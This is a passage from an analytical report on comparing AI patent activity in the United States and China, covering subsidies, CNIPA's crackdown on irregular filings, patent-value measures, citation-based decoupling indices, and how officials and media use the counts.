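In January 2021, CNIPA acknowledged that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and ordered an end to subsidies for applications (*Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration on More Strictly Regulating Patent Applications*, 2021). Payments for filing and examination had to stop by the end of June 2021 (Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner, *China to Cancel All Patent Subsidies*, 2021). Local governments could keep subsidizing granted patents, including foreign ones, until 2025. A year after the notice, CNIPA told them to cut these subsidies by at least 25 percentage points a year (Xinhua, *China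 to end patent subsidies by 2025*, 2022).

The phase-out may not be complete. In January 2026, Rui Wenbiao, a deputy head of CNIPA, said the office was still working to eliminate local subsidies, in remarks published in English by the National Law Review. Rui also said that nine government departments had jointly ruled out using patent numbers as a main criterion for promoting staff, assessing universities or certifying companies. That rule should weaken the incentives that remain after the subsidies end, if local officials follow it.

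CNIPA is also campaigning against what it calls abnormal or irregular applications, such as several applications for what is obviously the same invention. It investigated 597,000 irregular applications in 2024, down from 815,000 in 2021, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases Report on the Development of Building a Strong Intellectual Property Nation 2025* (2025). The 2024 figure is about 10% of all applications if it covers inventions, utility models and designs. The decline could mean that applicants are filing fewer irregular applications, but the number also depends on how thoroughly CNIPA looks for them.

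Some patent agencies have helped produce these applications. In a case described by the National Law Review, attorneys registered their qualifications with an agency but did not work there full-time. One neither wrote nor reviewed the applications filed in his name. The agency's clients withdrew 53 applications that officials had identified as irregular. CNIPA plans to step up the campaign in 2026, according to the National Law Review's *CNIPA Releases Work Report of the 2026 Directors' Conference* (2026).

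*CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (Wininger, 2026) reports that invention patent grants fell by 7% in 2025. The crackdown may have contributed, but one year's decline after a 13.5% rise in 2024 is weak evidence of a lasting change.

Applicants from China filed 1.9 million patent applications worldwide in 2025, according to Xinhua, about 6% more than WIPO's figures imply for 2024. Since applications have not collapsed, subsidies can't have been the main reason for most of the recent filings, unless other rewards, such as the tax cut, have taken their place. The AI counts can't be used for a similar test because the FGYZ data end in 2023, when local governments could still pay for granted patents.

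### Measuring importance with a language model

Boeing and colleagues tried to measure quality from the text of the patents. They used a multilingual language model from Cohere, a Canadian company, to convert the abstract of every invention application filed at CNIPA from 1985 to 2019 into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Abstracts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.

To compare two abstracts, the team used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two embeddings, a and b, point in the same direction:

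similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The result is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. The team then gave each patent a score for importance:

log importance = average similarity to patents from the next three years − average similarity to patents from the previous three years

A patent scores well if later patents resemble it and earlier ones don't. The team compared patents only within the same section of the IPC, so a patent on image recognition was not measured against one on fertilizer.

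The importance scores correlate with other signs of quality. Among applications from 2010, those that scored one standard deviation higher were about five percentage points more likely to be granted. Patents with higher scores also tended to receive more citations and to be granted sooner.

| Period | Yearly change in average importance | Largest contributor |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2002 | +28.3% | Overseas applicants |
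| 2002–2010 | −24.7% | Overseas applicants |
| 2010–2015 | +27.7% | Private Chinese firms |

The fall from 2002 to 2010 only partly fits the explanation that subsidies led to weak patents, because overseas applicants, who were not the main targets of local subsidies, account for nearly half of the decline. The recovery after 2010 is the best evidence in the study that Chinese patents improved, because private Chinese firms contributed most to it.

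Growth in a field raises the scores of its patents, which is a weakness that matters for AI. Suppose image-recognition patents have a similarity of 0.60 to each other and 0.50 to the other patents in their section. If their share of the section grows from 5% to 15%, the average similarity of any image-recognition patent to the section rises from 0.505 to 0.515, regardless of the patent's quality. If subsidies caused the growth, they would make the field's earlier patents look more important.

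The study also provides little evidence about recent AI patents. Its breakdown of the recovery stops in 2015, and the recovery was clearest in two patent classification sections that cover subjects such as food, medicine and chemistry, not in the section that contains computing. Boeing and his co-authors scored Chinese applications but not American ones, so the results can't show which country's patents are more important.

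By 2019, private Chinese firms spread their patents across technology classes much as owners of US patents did. Within each class, however, their abstracts resembled those of other companies in China more than those of overseas applicants or US patents. Language can't fully explain this, because overseas applicants at CNIPA also file in Chinese. Chinese firms may work on different problems within the same fields or describe their inventions differently, but neither would make their patents less valuable.

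### Is filing abroad a sign of value?

Analysts often treat international patent families as more valuable because foreign protection costs extra. By this measure, most generative AI patents look less valuable, since only about 9% of the families published in 2025 were international, according to WIPO.

The share of international families has fallen from about 14% in 2023, although their number rose by 71%, because purely domestic families grew faster. China accounts for most of the world's generative AI families, and its applicants mostly file at home, so China's growth lowers the worldwide share.

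Recent families also haven't had time to become international. The Shenzhen firm with the crack detector filed in China in March 2023 and could have asked CNIPA to publish the application within months. If it had then filed an international application, it could have waited until September 2025 to enter the American system. The family would have looked domestic for about two years, even if the firm had always planned to sell in the United States. Analysts can reduce this problem by leaving out the most recent years or giving every family the same amount of time to reach a second country.

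The other problem, which won't go away with time, is that some valuable inventions have no foreign market. State Grid, the state-owned company that runs most of China's electricity network, owns 1,144 generative AI families, 853 of which appeared in 2024 and 2025. A method for predicting faults in Chinese power lines could save State Grid a great deal of money without being worth patenting in the United States. An international count leaves out such methods, and it undercounts valuable inventions from companies in large countries more than from those in small ones.

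Local subsidies for granted patents also covered foreign patents. Managing IP's *Data: China firms' patent filings fall after gov cancels subsidies* reports that Chinese filings at major patent offices fell after the government cancelled the payments. Some of the earlier foreign filings may therefore have depended more on public money than on the value of the inventions.

### Volume filing outside China

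Japan's SoftBank owns the most generative AI patent families in the world, with 2,985, ahead of China's Tencent with 2,702. Tencent built its collection over more than a decade, while all but seven of SoftBank's families were published in 2024 and 2025, almost all of them in 2025.

A large portfolio can help a company bargain over licenses or discourage rivals from suing, even if few of its patents are worth much individually. The number of patents held by SoftBank or a Chinese company doesn't by itself show whether those patents are good or bad.

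Companies can also do important work in AI with hardly any patents. OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, and WIPO suggests that it relies more on trade secrets and speed. Patent counts for the United States leave out almost all of that work, so counts can understate invention as well as exaggerate it.

### What do share prices show?

*AI Patents in the United States and China* estimates the value of patents from the stock market, using a method that Kogan, Papanikolaou, Seru and Stoffman published in 2017. If a patent is valuable, the owner's share price should rise when investors learn that the office has granted it. The method starts with the abnormal return, which is how much better the shares did than the market over a few days around the grant. Most of that movement has nothing to do with the patent, so a statistical filter estimates the part that does. The value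 is then:

value per patent = (company's market value × return credited to patents) ÷ (patents granted that day × (1 − probability of a grant))

The last term adjusts for the fact that investors already expected many of the grants, so the price moves by less than the full value. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion and the filter attributes a 0.01% stock return to five patents granted on the same day. That is $5 million, or $1 million per patent. If investors had given each patent a 56% chance of being granted, its estimated full value is $1 million ÷ 0.44, or about $2.3 million.

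Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu used published estimates of patent value for American companies and applied the same method to listed Chinese ones. In both countries, AI patents in all seven fields of AI were worth more on average than other patents. This premium was largest in natural language processing, knowledge processing and vision in China, and in machine learning, planning and natural language processing in the United States.

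The team argues that this is hard to reconcile with the idea that subsidies alone explain Chinese patenting. The premium is some evidence against that idea, but weaker evidence than it appears. The method assumes that no patent has a negative value, so it always gives a positive estimate, even for a patent that investors ignore. Positive values for Chinese AI patents therefore prove little by themselves, and only the difference between AI and other patents is informative.

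That difference could come from the companies rather than the patents. The same percentage return produces 100 times as much value at a company worth $1 trillion as at one worth $10 billion. If the largest companies receive a larger share of AI patents than of other patents, the average for AI will be higher even if investors value AI no more than other technologies. The method also gives the same value to every patent a company receives on the same day, whether or not it involves AI. Comparing AI and other patents within the same company would show how much of the difference remains, but the published comparison uses overall averages.

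Share prices can reflect government incentives too. If one more patent helps a company qualify for a lower tax rate, investors should value that patent even if the invention is useless.

The estimates cover only listed companies, which leaves out much of Chinese AI. Seven of the ten largest holders of AI patents at CNIPA (five universities, State Grid and Huawei) have no share price of their own. The start-ups and small firms that had the most to gain from a subsidy are also mostly missing.

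The estimates for the two countries are also not on the same scale. The American values are in 1982 dollars and the Chinese values in 1990 yuan, so converting them would require choosing an exchange rate and a price index. Even after conversion, American patents would tend to look more valuable because American companies have higher market values. The paper is also inconsistent about which event it uses to value Chinese patents. It is the grant in the main text but the publication in a figure note. These can be more than a year apart, and investors learn different things from them.

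### How long owners keep their patents

An owner must pay renewal fees to keep a patent in force, every year in China and three times over its life in the United States. Owners usually stop paying when a patent is no longer worth the fee, so renewals give some idea of a patent's value, even when its owner is a university or an unlisted company.

Many Chinese patents lapse early. Of the patent applications filed at CNIPA in 2000 and eventually granted, more than two-thirds lapsed before their full term because the owners stopped paying renewal fees, Boeing and his co-authors report in an appendix. The share is lower for later patents, partly because they have had less time to lapse. Owners who stopped paying did so about ten years after filing, on average.

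*Patent statistics* reviews older research that used renewal data and found that Chinese owners' patents in China were worth less than foreign owners'. This is partly because foreign companies choose which inventions are worth protecting in China, while Chinese companies file there by default. A similar gap would probably appear between American and foreign owners at the USPTO.

Most of the renewal evidence for AI patents does not exist yet. CNIPA granted 28% of the Chinese AI patents in the FGYZ data in 2023, and their owners won't face the higher fees of later years until the 2030s. A fair comparison would follow patents granted to domestic owners in the same year at each office. It would also allow for the different fee schedules, because not paying a small annual fee means something different from not paying a large one.

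### Does China's own measure show rising quality?

CNIPA's main evidence of improvement is the growing number of "high-value" invention patents. China had 2.36 million of them at the end of June 2026, or 16.8 per 10,000 people, according to China Daily's *Patent push aimed at improving innovation* (2026). China Daily also reports that they made up 43.1% of all valid invention patents in 2025, up 2.9 percentage points since 2020.

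According to a CNIPA official in China Daily's *Plan aimed at developing more high-value patents* (2026), a patent counts as high-value if it meets any of four criteria: it belongs to a strategic emerging industry, has an overseas family member, stays in force for more than ten years, or wins a national award. The last three are at least somewhat related to value, but more than 70% of high-value patents are in strategic industries, which include next-generation information technology. An AI patent can therefore count as high-value because of its subject alone, and the number of high-value patents will rise as Chinese companies file more AI patents, even if their quality stays the same.

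CNIPA's survey of patent owners is more informative. Companies had put 54.0% of their invention patents to industrial use in 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, according to GMT8 Press's *"China Patent Survey Report 2025" released* (2026). They obtained 87.4% through research and development, up 2.9 percentage points since 2021, which implies that about one in eight came from other sources. These figures suggest gradual improvement, but they are self-reported and do not separate AI from other fields.

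Stricter examination may raise quality further. Rui says that CNIPA now assesses inventiveness more rigorously and encourages universities to evaluate inventions before applying. CNIPA's rejection rate had already risen from under 5% for applications filed in 2000 to about 20% for those filed in 2015. That increase could reflect stricter examination, weaker applications or both.

The Chinese government wants more than 22 high-value patents for every 10,000 people by 2030. This is a better target than a simple count of patents, but local officials could still meet it without better inventions, for example by steering applicants toward strategic industries or paying to keep old patents in force.

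## What can citations between the two systems show?

Citations show that American and Chinese patents refer to each other more than they did twenty years ago, but they are weak evidence that either country depends on the other. *AI Patents in the United States and China* draws the stronger conclusions that Chinese AI inventors rely more on American technology than American inventors do on Chinese technology, and that the two countries are not decoupling (splitting into separate systems that ignore each other's work).

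A patent's backward citations are the earlier documents it lists, and its forward citations are the later patents that list it. Economists often treat forward citations as a rough sign of influence. China IPR's *Using and Misusing Chinese Patent Data* (2026) points out that citations from unrelated owners usually mean more than a company's citations to its own patents, and that some very valuable patents receive few citations.

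### Who adds the citations?

American law requires inventors, their attorneys and anyone else closely involved in an application to disclose earlier work they know of that could affect whether the claims are patentable. If they withhold something in bad faith, the owner can lose every claim in the patent. In close cases, the USPTO's *Duty of Disclosure, Candor, and Good Faith* advises applicants to consider submitting the information and predicts that most will want to. The examiner then searches for earlier work and adds citations.

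Chinese applicants face much less pressure to disclose prior art, and most of the citations recorded for Chinese patents come from examiners. When a Chinese patent cites an American one, it often means that a CNIPA examiner found a similar, older patent, which the inventor may never have read.

An office's citation rules can greatly change the number of citations. *Measuring China's Patent Quality* (Boeing and Mueller, 2019) describes an older comparison between the USPTO and the European Patent Office, which leaves citing to its examiners. Domestic applications at the USPTO had three times as many citations on average. The gap largely disappeared when both offices searched under the same international rules, so it probably had little to do with the inventions.

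The American rule can also produce citations across borders. Suppose a CNIPA examiner cited three Chinese patents against the Shenzhen firm's crack detector. The USPTO encourages applicants to check the prior art that foreign offices found for the same invention, so the firm's attorney submits all three, and they appear on the American patent. A count by office then shows an American patent citing Chinese technology three times, although no American inventor took part. This has many chances to happen, since Chinese applicants filed 49,740 invention applications in the United States in 2023, according to China IPR.

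### Language, missing data and age

Examiners may find American patents more easily because English is more widely read than Chinese, although USPTO examiners can get translations. Language can also make a foreign citation look domestic. WIPO's rules for international searches encourage examiners to cite the member of a patent family that is in the same language as the application. If a CNIPA examiner cites the Chinese member of the patent family for an IBM invention, the citation appears in a count by patent office as one Chinese patent citing another. Analysts can avoid this by counting citations between families and assigning each family to its inventors' country.

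Researchers have also had trouble getting complete Chinese citation data. CNIPA did not publicly disclose its citation data when Boeing and Mueller wrote in 2019. Fang, Gu, Yan and Zhu took their citations from Google Patents and left out China's figures for 2004 to 2006 because there were too few.

Citations can be hard to match to patents even when the data are complete. Lerner and colleagues found that Chinese patents tend to cite the first publication of an earlier application instead of the granted patent. Before April 2010, the two documents had different numbers. An analyst who searches only for the granted patent's number would miss many citations to older Chinese patents.

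Older patents have also had more time to collect citations. This favors the United States, which built up its AI patents earlier.

### The American share of citations

Stanford HAI reports that American patents receive 51.9% of forward citations to AI patents, compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents and 6.9% for Japanese ones. The figures cover patents granted from 2010 to 2024, counted by family instead of by individual filing.

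The report contrasts the American share of citations with the American share of AI patents, 12.1%, but that figure is for 2024 alone, and China's share was much smaller earlier in the period. With the 2024 shares, the average American patent appears to receive nearly 11 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The totals for 2010 to 2023 from *Owning the Intelligence* lower the ratio to about five, though this is a rough estimate because the two sources assign patents to countries differently.

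Stanford HAI also measures how long patents take to receive their first citation, which is fairer because it compares patents at the same number of years after publication. About 19% of American AI patents are still uncited at the end of the ten-year period, compared with 44% of Chinese ones.

Neither comparison adjusts for the two countries' different citation rules. Patents mostly cite other patents from the same country, and American patents tend to list more citations. An American patent may therefore receive more citations than an equally influential Chinese one. Leaving out domestic citations would reduce this problem, but Stanford HAI doesn't publish shares that exclude them.

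The report also describes American filings as citing Chinese patents often, and Chinese filings as citing American patents far less. This pattern and the finding that Chinese AI relies more on American technology can both be true, because Fang and his co-authors measure citations relative to the number of patents available and to how often each country cites its own.

### Relative citation propensity

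Fang and his co-authors calculate what they call relative citation propensity. For Chinese patents in a given year, it is:

propensity to cite US patents = (citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

The numbers of patents cover all patents each office granted before that year. A value of 1 means Chinese patents are as likely to cite any given American patent as any given Chinese one, and a value below 1 means they are more likely to cite the Chinese one. Swapping the countries gives the American propensity to cite Chinese patents.

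Suppose there are 800 American and 500 Chinese patents available to cite. This year's Chinese patents cite American patents 40 times and Chinese patents 100 times. This year's American patents cite Chinese patents 60 times and American patents 1,200 times. Then:

Chinese propensity = (40 ÷ 800) ÷ (100 ÷ 500) = 0.25

American propensity = (60 ÷ 500) ÷ (1,200 ÷ 800) = 0.08

According to Stanford HAI, American patents make more cross-border citations than Chinese patents, 60 against 40. But a citation in a Chinese patent is about three times as likely to cross the border, because American patents cite each other much more than Chinese patents do.

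If American disclosure rules doubled every kind of citation in American patents, the American propensity would stay at 0.08. But applicants may mostly disclose patents from their own country, which they know best, so the rules might not increase every kind equally. The table shows how this and other changes would affect the example even if what inventors learned from each other stayed the same.

| Change to the example | Chinese propensity to cite US patents | American propensity to cite Chinese patents |
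|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Count only examiners' citations in American patents (50 to Chinese patents, 400 to American ones) | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Database misses a fifth of all citations to Chinese patents | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| CNIPA grants another 250 patents that nobody cites | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Leave out 400 American patents that are too old for anyone to cite | 0.50 | 0.04 |

In the second row, most of the gap between the countries disappears once applicants' citations are removed. The fourth row matters because Chinese subsidies encouraged weak patents. Fang and his co-authors divide by the number of patents so that the rapid growth in Chinese patents won't look like closer ties with the United States. This works only if new patents are as likely to be cited as existing ones. If many are less likely to be cited, China will seem to rely more on American technology because it has granted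 more patents.

### What the AI figures show

Fang and his co-authors report that each country's propensity to cite the other's patents has risen since about 2005, for AI and for other technologies. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, whereas American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. These differences are largest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware.

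A large increase in weak Chinese patents could explain some of the rise in the Chinese propensity, but it would lower the American one, so the American increase must have another cause. American inventors may be learning more from China, but better translations and more Chinese companies filing at the USPTO could have the same effect.

The differences between AI and other patents may partly reflect differences in AI's share of each country's patents, because the formula divides by all patents, not just those about AI. Suppose 10% of American patents and 5% of Chinese patents are about AI, and AI patents in both countries cite other AI patents at random, regardless of nationality. The Chinese propensity for AI would be 10% ÷ 5%, or 2, and the American one would be 0.5. For other technologies, both would be close to 1 if those patents also cited each other at random. Chinese AI would therefore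 seem to rely on the United States even though neither country's patents were favored.

This could have had a large effect in the mid-2010s. In 2014, AI made up 15% of the USPTO's grants but 3% of CNIPA's. By the start of 2023, according to the paper's totals, AI accounted for about 11% of the American patents available to cite and 10% of the Chinese ones. A large gap in citations in 2023 would therefore be much better evidence of reliance on American technology than the same gap in 2014.

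### Do the studies disagree about decoupling?

The propensity measure comes from Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, which covers all technologies. They combine the two propensities in two ways:

decoupling = 1 − (Chinese propensity + American propensity) ÷ 2

China's dependence = Chinese propensity − American propensity

In the example above, decoupling is 0.835 and dependence is 0.17. Decoupling would be 1 if neither country ever cited the other, and 0 if patents cited foreign and domestic work equally.

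Han, Jiang and Mei found that integration between the two countries rose steadily over the first two decades of the century, while China's dependence on the United States rose in the first decade and fell in the second. Fang and his co-authors misdescribe this result as integration rising and then weakening. In an earlier draft, *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling, Innovation, and Firm Performance* (2022), Han, Jiang and Mei saw signs of decoupling from 2018 but cautioned that the period was too short to be sure. Their April 2026 summary, which uses data up to 2021, still describes integration as rising steadily.

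The two studies therefore agree about integration. Their findings on dependence may also be compatible, because the AI paper doesn't report how the gap between the two countries' propensities changed. For example, if the Chinese propensity rose from 0.20 to 0.25 and the American one from 0.02 to 0.10, both would be higher, but China's dependence, which is the gap between them, would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.15.

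The choice of field probably explains more of the remaining difference than the period or the data. In the 2022 draft, newer fields, including machine learning and neural networks, were more decoupled than older ones, and China's dependence on the United States fell faster in them. Software and semiconductors were among the fields where that dependence was greatest. The FGYZ definition of AI covers about a fifth of the patents each office granted in 2023, so it probably includes many that Han, Jiang and Mei would count as software or semiconductors.

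The AI paper's data run to 2023, but the extra years can't explain a difference that began around 2009. Both teams' data are missing Chinese citations from the mid-2000s, so the early trend is uncertain, but the missing citations matter less for later years.

Han and colleagues also ran two checks that would be useful for AI. They repeated their analysis using only patents owned by each office's domestic applicants, and then using only Chinese patents whose owners had renewed them at least three times. The patterns were similar both times, so foreign owners and quickly abandoned patents don't seem to explain the overall trends. Fang and his co-authors report neither check for their AI propensities.

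### Using only examiners' citations

Boeing and Mueller tried to avoid differences between national rules by using international applications under the Patent Cooperation Treaty. For each application, an examiner writes a search report and decides which earlier documents to cite. The examiners work in different national offices, but they all follow WIPO's rules.

The team compared Chinese applications with those from the rest of the world in the same year and technology:

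index = average citations per Chinese application ÷ average citations per non-Chinese application

A value of 100% means that the two groups are cited equally often. The team counted citations from the first three years and calculated three versions of the index for 34,738 Chinese applications from 2001 to 2009.

| Citations counted | 2001 | 2009 | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| From other countries | 44.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% |
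| Also from other applicants in the same country | 37.3% | 89.1% | 61.6% |
| Also from the same applicant | 36.3% | 151.8% | 90.0% |

Chinese applications fell further behind the rest of the world by the first measure but overtook it by the last. Even if examiners' searches are standardized, the result still depends on whose citations are counted.

To decide which citation count was most reliable, Boeing and Mueller checked whether listed Chinese companies with more accumulated research spending received more citations per application. These companies did receive more foreign citations, but spending had no clear relationship with domestic citations or with companies' citations to their own work. In Germany, where companies had no comparable patent subsidies, all three counts were higher for companies with more accumulated research spending. Boeing and Mueller conclude that Chinese policies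 encouraged filings that inflated domestic citations.

Examiners abroad may overlook Chinese documents, which would make foreign citations understate Chinese influence, but correcting for language raised the foreign index only from 32.1% to 35.6%. Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecommunications companies, filed about a third of the Chinese applications, so the averages depend heavily on how those two companies patent.

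The index covers all technologies and ends before the AI boom, so readers can infer little from it about Chinese AI today. It also measures the influence of Chinese applications on the rest of the world, not on the United States in particular. But the same method could work for AI. An analyst could take international AI applications from both countries and count how often each country's applications cite the other's inventions within a fixed number of years, using only the citations in the search reports. This would leave out most Chinese AI patents, which applicants file only at home, but it would remove many of the distortions in the FGYZ comparison.

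### Does "dependence" or "no decoupling" follow?

Chinese AI patents cite American patents more than American AI patents cite Chinese ones, relative to how often each group cites its own country's patents. This gap doesn't establish dependence, since some of it could come from disclosure rules, missing citations and the number of weak Chinese patents. The formula also counts American patents of every age and technology, so it can't show that Chinese inventors rely on the "frontier" of American AI, as Fang and his co-authors put it.

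Stanford SCCEI's brief on the paper describes the dependency as "deepening". Rising citations in both directions don't establish that, and across all technologies the dependency has weakened since 2009. By 2019, American patents had a higher propensity than Chinese patents to cite across the border in about 43% of technology classes, which is how the 2022 draft measures a Chinese lead. Boeing and colleagues, who compared patent texts instead of citations, also found that American knowledge became less important to Chinese patenting up to 2019.

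Citations show only a weak connection between the two systems, although "no decoupling" is a fair description of the trend. After adjusting for the number of patents available to cite, American and Chinese patents cited each other at only about 7% of the rate at which they cited domestic patents. This corresponds to an average decoupling score of 0.93 in the 2022 draft, compared with 0.51 between the United States and the European Union.

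An average can also hide sharp breaks in particular fields. *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that tensions between the two countries significantly reduced knowledge flows, but only in certain technologies. Flows to China and flows to the United States fell in mostly different fields.

The AI data also end too early to show the full effect of recent restrictions. The United States introduced broad controls on exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and most patents granted in 2023 come from applications filed before then.

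Even up-to-date citations would miss some kinds of decoupling. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking US China Decoupling in AI* (2025) divides decoupling into declining collaboration, changes in dependence, and divergence between the two countries' technologies. Citations provide little evidence about joint research and none about who can buy advanced chips. Because patents are public, a Chinese engineer can study an American chip design even if export controls prevent the engineer's company from buying the chip. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that after American sanctions, Chinese firms in the targeted sectors performed worse yet became less decoupled from American technology by the citation measure.

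## How are the counts used in arguments over who leads in AI?

Officials and journalists often cite AI patent counts as evidence of which country leads in AI, and they tend to leave out the conditions attached to the counts. Much of the coverage in 2026 drew on either Stanford's AI Index or WIPO's report on generative AI.

### The 74.2% share

The AI Index attributes 74.2% of the AI patents granted in 2024 to China and 12.1% to the United States, counting each patent family under the office that granted it first. In a footnote, Stanford HAI advises caution in reading its patent charts because patent laws and standards differ between countries. The same chapter reports that American patents receive more than half of all citations to AI patents.

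Stanford HAI's own summary, *Inside the AI Index* (2026), omits the footnote but says in one sentence that the United States has more top-tier models and higher-impact patents, while China leads in publications, citations, patent output and industrial robots. The opening sentence of Xinhua's *China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026) lists all four Chinese leads but neither of the American ones.

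News outlets in both countries made a similar omission, comparing citations to research papers, where China leads, but not citations to patents, where the United States leads. Cheng (2026), in the China Daily article *Report affirms China's AI rise*, describes China's "growing dominance" in influential papers and intellectual property. Rogelberg (2026), in the Fortune article *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, lists patents among the areas where China is ahead. Both acknowledge that the United States produces more top models. Cheng also gives the American share of AI papers as 7.6%, which is India's figure; the American share is 7.3%.

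*China closes the AI model gap*, a CIW newsletter article for a general audience, reports that China dominates in patent volume while the United States retains influence. But it also says that China "holds" 97,990 AI patents, which makes one year's grants sound like everything Chinese owners have. The figure leaves out patents from earlier years and includes foreign companies' inventions if CNIPA was the first office to grant a patent on them.

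Stanford's AI Index summary page also simplifies the findings on American patents. It states that the United States "retains higher-impact patents" but omits the full chapter's warnings that researchers have questioned the link between citations and technological impact, and that every country's patents mostly cite domestic ones. Since American disclosure rules add citations, the summary's wording probably overstates the American advantage.

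### WIPO's generative AI ranking

WIPO counted more than 43,000 generative AI patent families from inventors in China in 2024 and 2025. In its press release, WIPO calls China the largest source "by a substantial margin". It names SoftBank, a Japanese company, as the leading applicant.

Yang Fan, a spokesperson for the state-backed China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, cited the WIPO report at a press conference on July 31, 2026. According to Guangming Daily, a party newspaper, Yang said that China's patent holdings kept an "absolute lead" and that Chinese organizations took four of the top five places. The newspaper's account does not mention that SoftBank came first. The council also has a commercial interest in the subject. It owns two patent agencies, one of which has handled more than 2,300 AI patent applications, and Yang described their AI business at the same event.

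The word "holdings" also implies that the patents have been granted. WIPO counts families from their first publication, so many contain only applications that no examiner has approved. WIPO encourages the confusion by calling the applicants "patent owners".

People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, stayed closer to the WIPO data. Its July 17 article ranks SoftBank first and reports that China accounted for nearly 77% of the families published in the two years. It leaves out WIPO's caution that only about 9% of the 2025 families were international, partly because Chinese applicants file mostly at home. It also reports China's growth rate of 64% a year but omits the American rate of 92%.

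Those growth rates mean that China's lead shrank in relative terms. WIPO counts about 1,185 American families in 2023 and 4,380 in 2025. Over the same two years, the ratio of Chinese to American families changed by a factor of:

(1.64 ÷ 1.92)² = 0.73

The ratio of Chinese to US families was between 5.5 and 6.8 in 2025, so it must have been between about 7.5 and 9.4 in 2023. Over the same period, the gap in the number of families at least doubled, from under 10,000 to about 20,000 or more. A writer can therefore truthfully report that China is pulling away, using the gap, or that the United States is catching up, using the ratio.

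Careful trade publications also make mistakes. IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* includes the point about international families and gives both countries' growth rates. But it dates WIPO's 2023 total of 14,000 families to 2013, which would make two years of growth look like twelve.

### The Stanford brief on the new classifier

SCCEI's brief is for readers who may not read *AI Patents in the United States and China* itself. It says that the US government's classifier finds fewer than 40% of AI patents, while the new one finds over 91%, "enabling the first reliable U.S.-China comparison".

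The brief does not mention that the two figures come from tests of very different difficulty, and it describes the original USPTO classifier but not the 2023 update. Even if the competing classifier were more accurate on US patents in a fair test, that would not make the comparison with China reliable, because nobody has published its precision or recall on Chinese patents.

The SCCEI brief puts China's lead in 2023 at nearly four to one, as the paper's data show, which is more accurate than the paper's own "factor of two".

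The brief also argues against the view that subsidies explain China's AI patents. It reports that AI patents are worth more than other patents on the stock market, "including patents held by China's SOEs [state-owned enterprises] and universities". Universities, unlike some state-owned companies, have no listed shares, so share prices can't show what a university's own patents are worth.

SCCEI also argues that private Chinese firms cite patents from universities and state-owned companies more than patents from other private firms, by 0.533 to 0.467. It takes this as a sign that firms voluntarily build on state-sector research. However, examiners add most of the citations in Chinese patents, so the firms may not have chosen them.

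The comparison also combines universities and state-owned companies and sets them against private firms alone. The figures add up to 1, so they are probably shares of a single total. If so, universities and state-owned companies average about 0.27, well below the 0.467 for private firms. That would suggest that private firms' patents are the most likely to be cited by other private firms, although state-sector patents also matter.

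### What people conclude from the counts

Yang and Cheng treat patents as one sign that China has a broader lead or that America's lead is fading. IPWatchdog cites the WIPO ranking as evidence of the "dominant position" that China is securing in a critical sector. China does lead in patenting, but this reading also depends on patents being a good guide to who has the best technology.

Others discount the numbers. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, cautions that headline figures for generative AI patents need "careful decomposition". Economists make a fuller case, but their studies are about Chinese patents in general, not AI patents. Wei and his co-authors found that companies filed low-quality patents to qualify for a tax cut, and Boeing and Mueller concluded that government policies inflated domestic citations.

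WIPO's data give some reason to doubt that subsidies caused the recent surge in generative AI patenting. Given the 18-month publication delay, most of the patent families published in 2024 and 2025 were first filed in mid-2022 or later, after China's June 2021 deadline for local governments to stop paying for applications. Generative AI patenting also grew faster in the United States, where Chinese subsidies had little effect, so ChatGPT's success is a more likely cause of the growth in both countries. But payments for granted patents could continue until 2025, and the tax cut may have encouraged some filings, so weak patents could make up a large part of China's total.

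A third reading is that China is applying AI widely, whether or not it has the best models. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), makes this argument without relying on patents. Congress created the commission to study the security effects of trade with China. The paper argues that Chinese factories that use AI produce industrial data, which companies can use to improve their systems. Open models reduce the computing power this takes, so American limits on advanced chips may not stop China from gaining an advantage in manufacturing.

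The ownership of generative AI patents fits this reading. Fifteen of the 25 largest owners in WIPO's ranking are Chinese, and together they hold 15,517 patent families. An insurer (Ping An), two electricity grid companies and a mobile phone operator hold about 30% of these. According to WIPO, the patents of State Grid, one of the grid companies, reflect uses such as predicting equipment faults and planning infrastructure. The five American owners in the ranking (Alphabet, Microsoft, IBM, Adobe and Nvidia) are all technology companies.

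Still, a patent on predicting faults doesn't show that State Grid uses the method. Robot installations are more direct evidence of automation, though not all robots use AI. Rogelberg reports more than 295,000 industrial robot installations in China and 34,200 in the United States.

### What American officials argue from

Recent American reports on the AI race focus on models, chips and data. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its five main findings, none of which is about patents, cover how widely American companies use Chinese models, why those models are attractive, how their developers made progress, what the Chinese government wants, and the security risks.

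The committee finds that Chinese open-weight models perform close to the frontier and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the same price and performance. But it also finds that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can extract capabilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A patent count would not show distillation or its benefits.

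Two days earlier, USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) devoted a chapter to China's efforts to control the technologies behind AI, from chip manufacturing to model weights. Other American officials have described the race in units of time. According to Cheng, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April 2026 that the American lead might be only three to six months.

Chinese officials have an obvious reason to cite patents, since China leads by a wide margin. American officials who want Congress to act have more use for evidence about Chinese models that American companies already rely on. Each side's choice of evidence is therefore a poor guide to how much patents matter.

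### Inventions that never become patents

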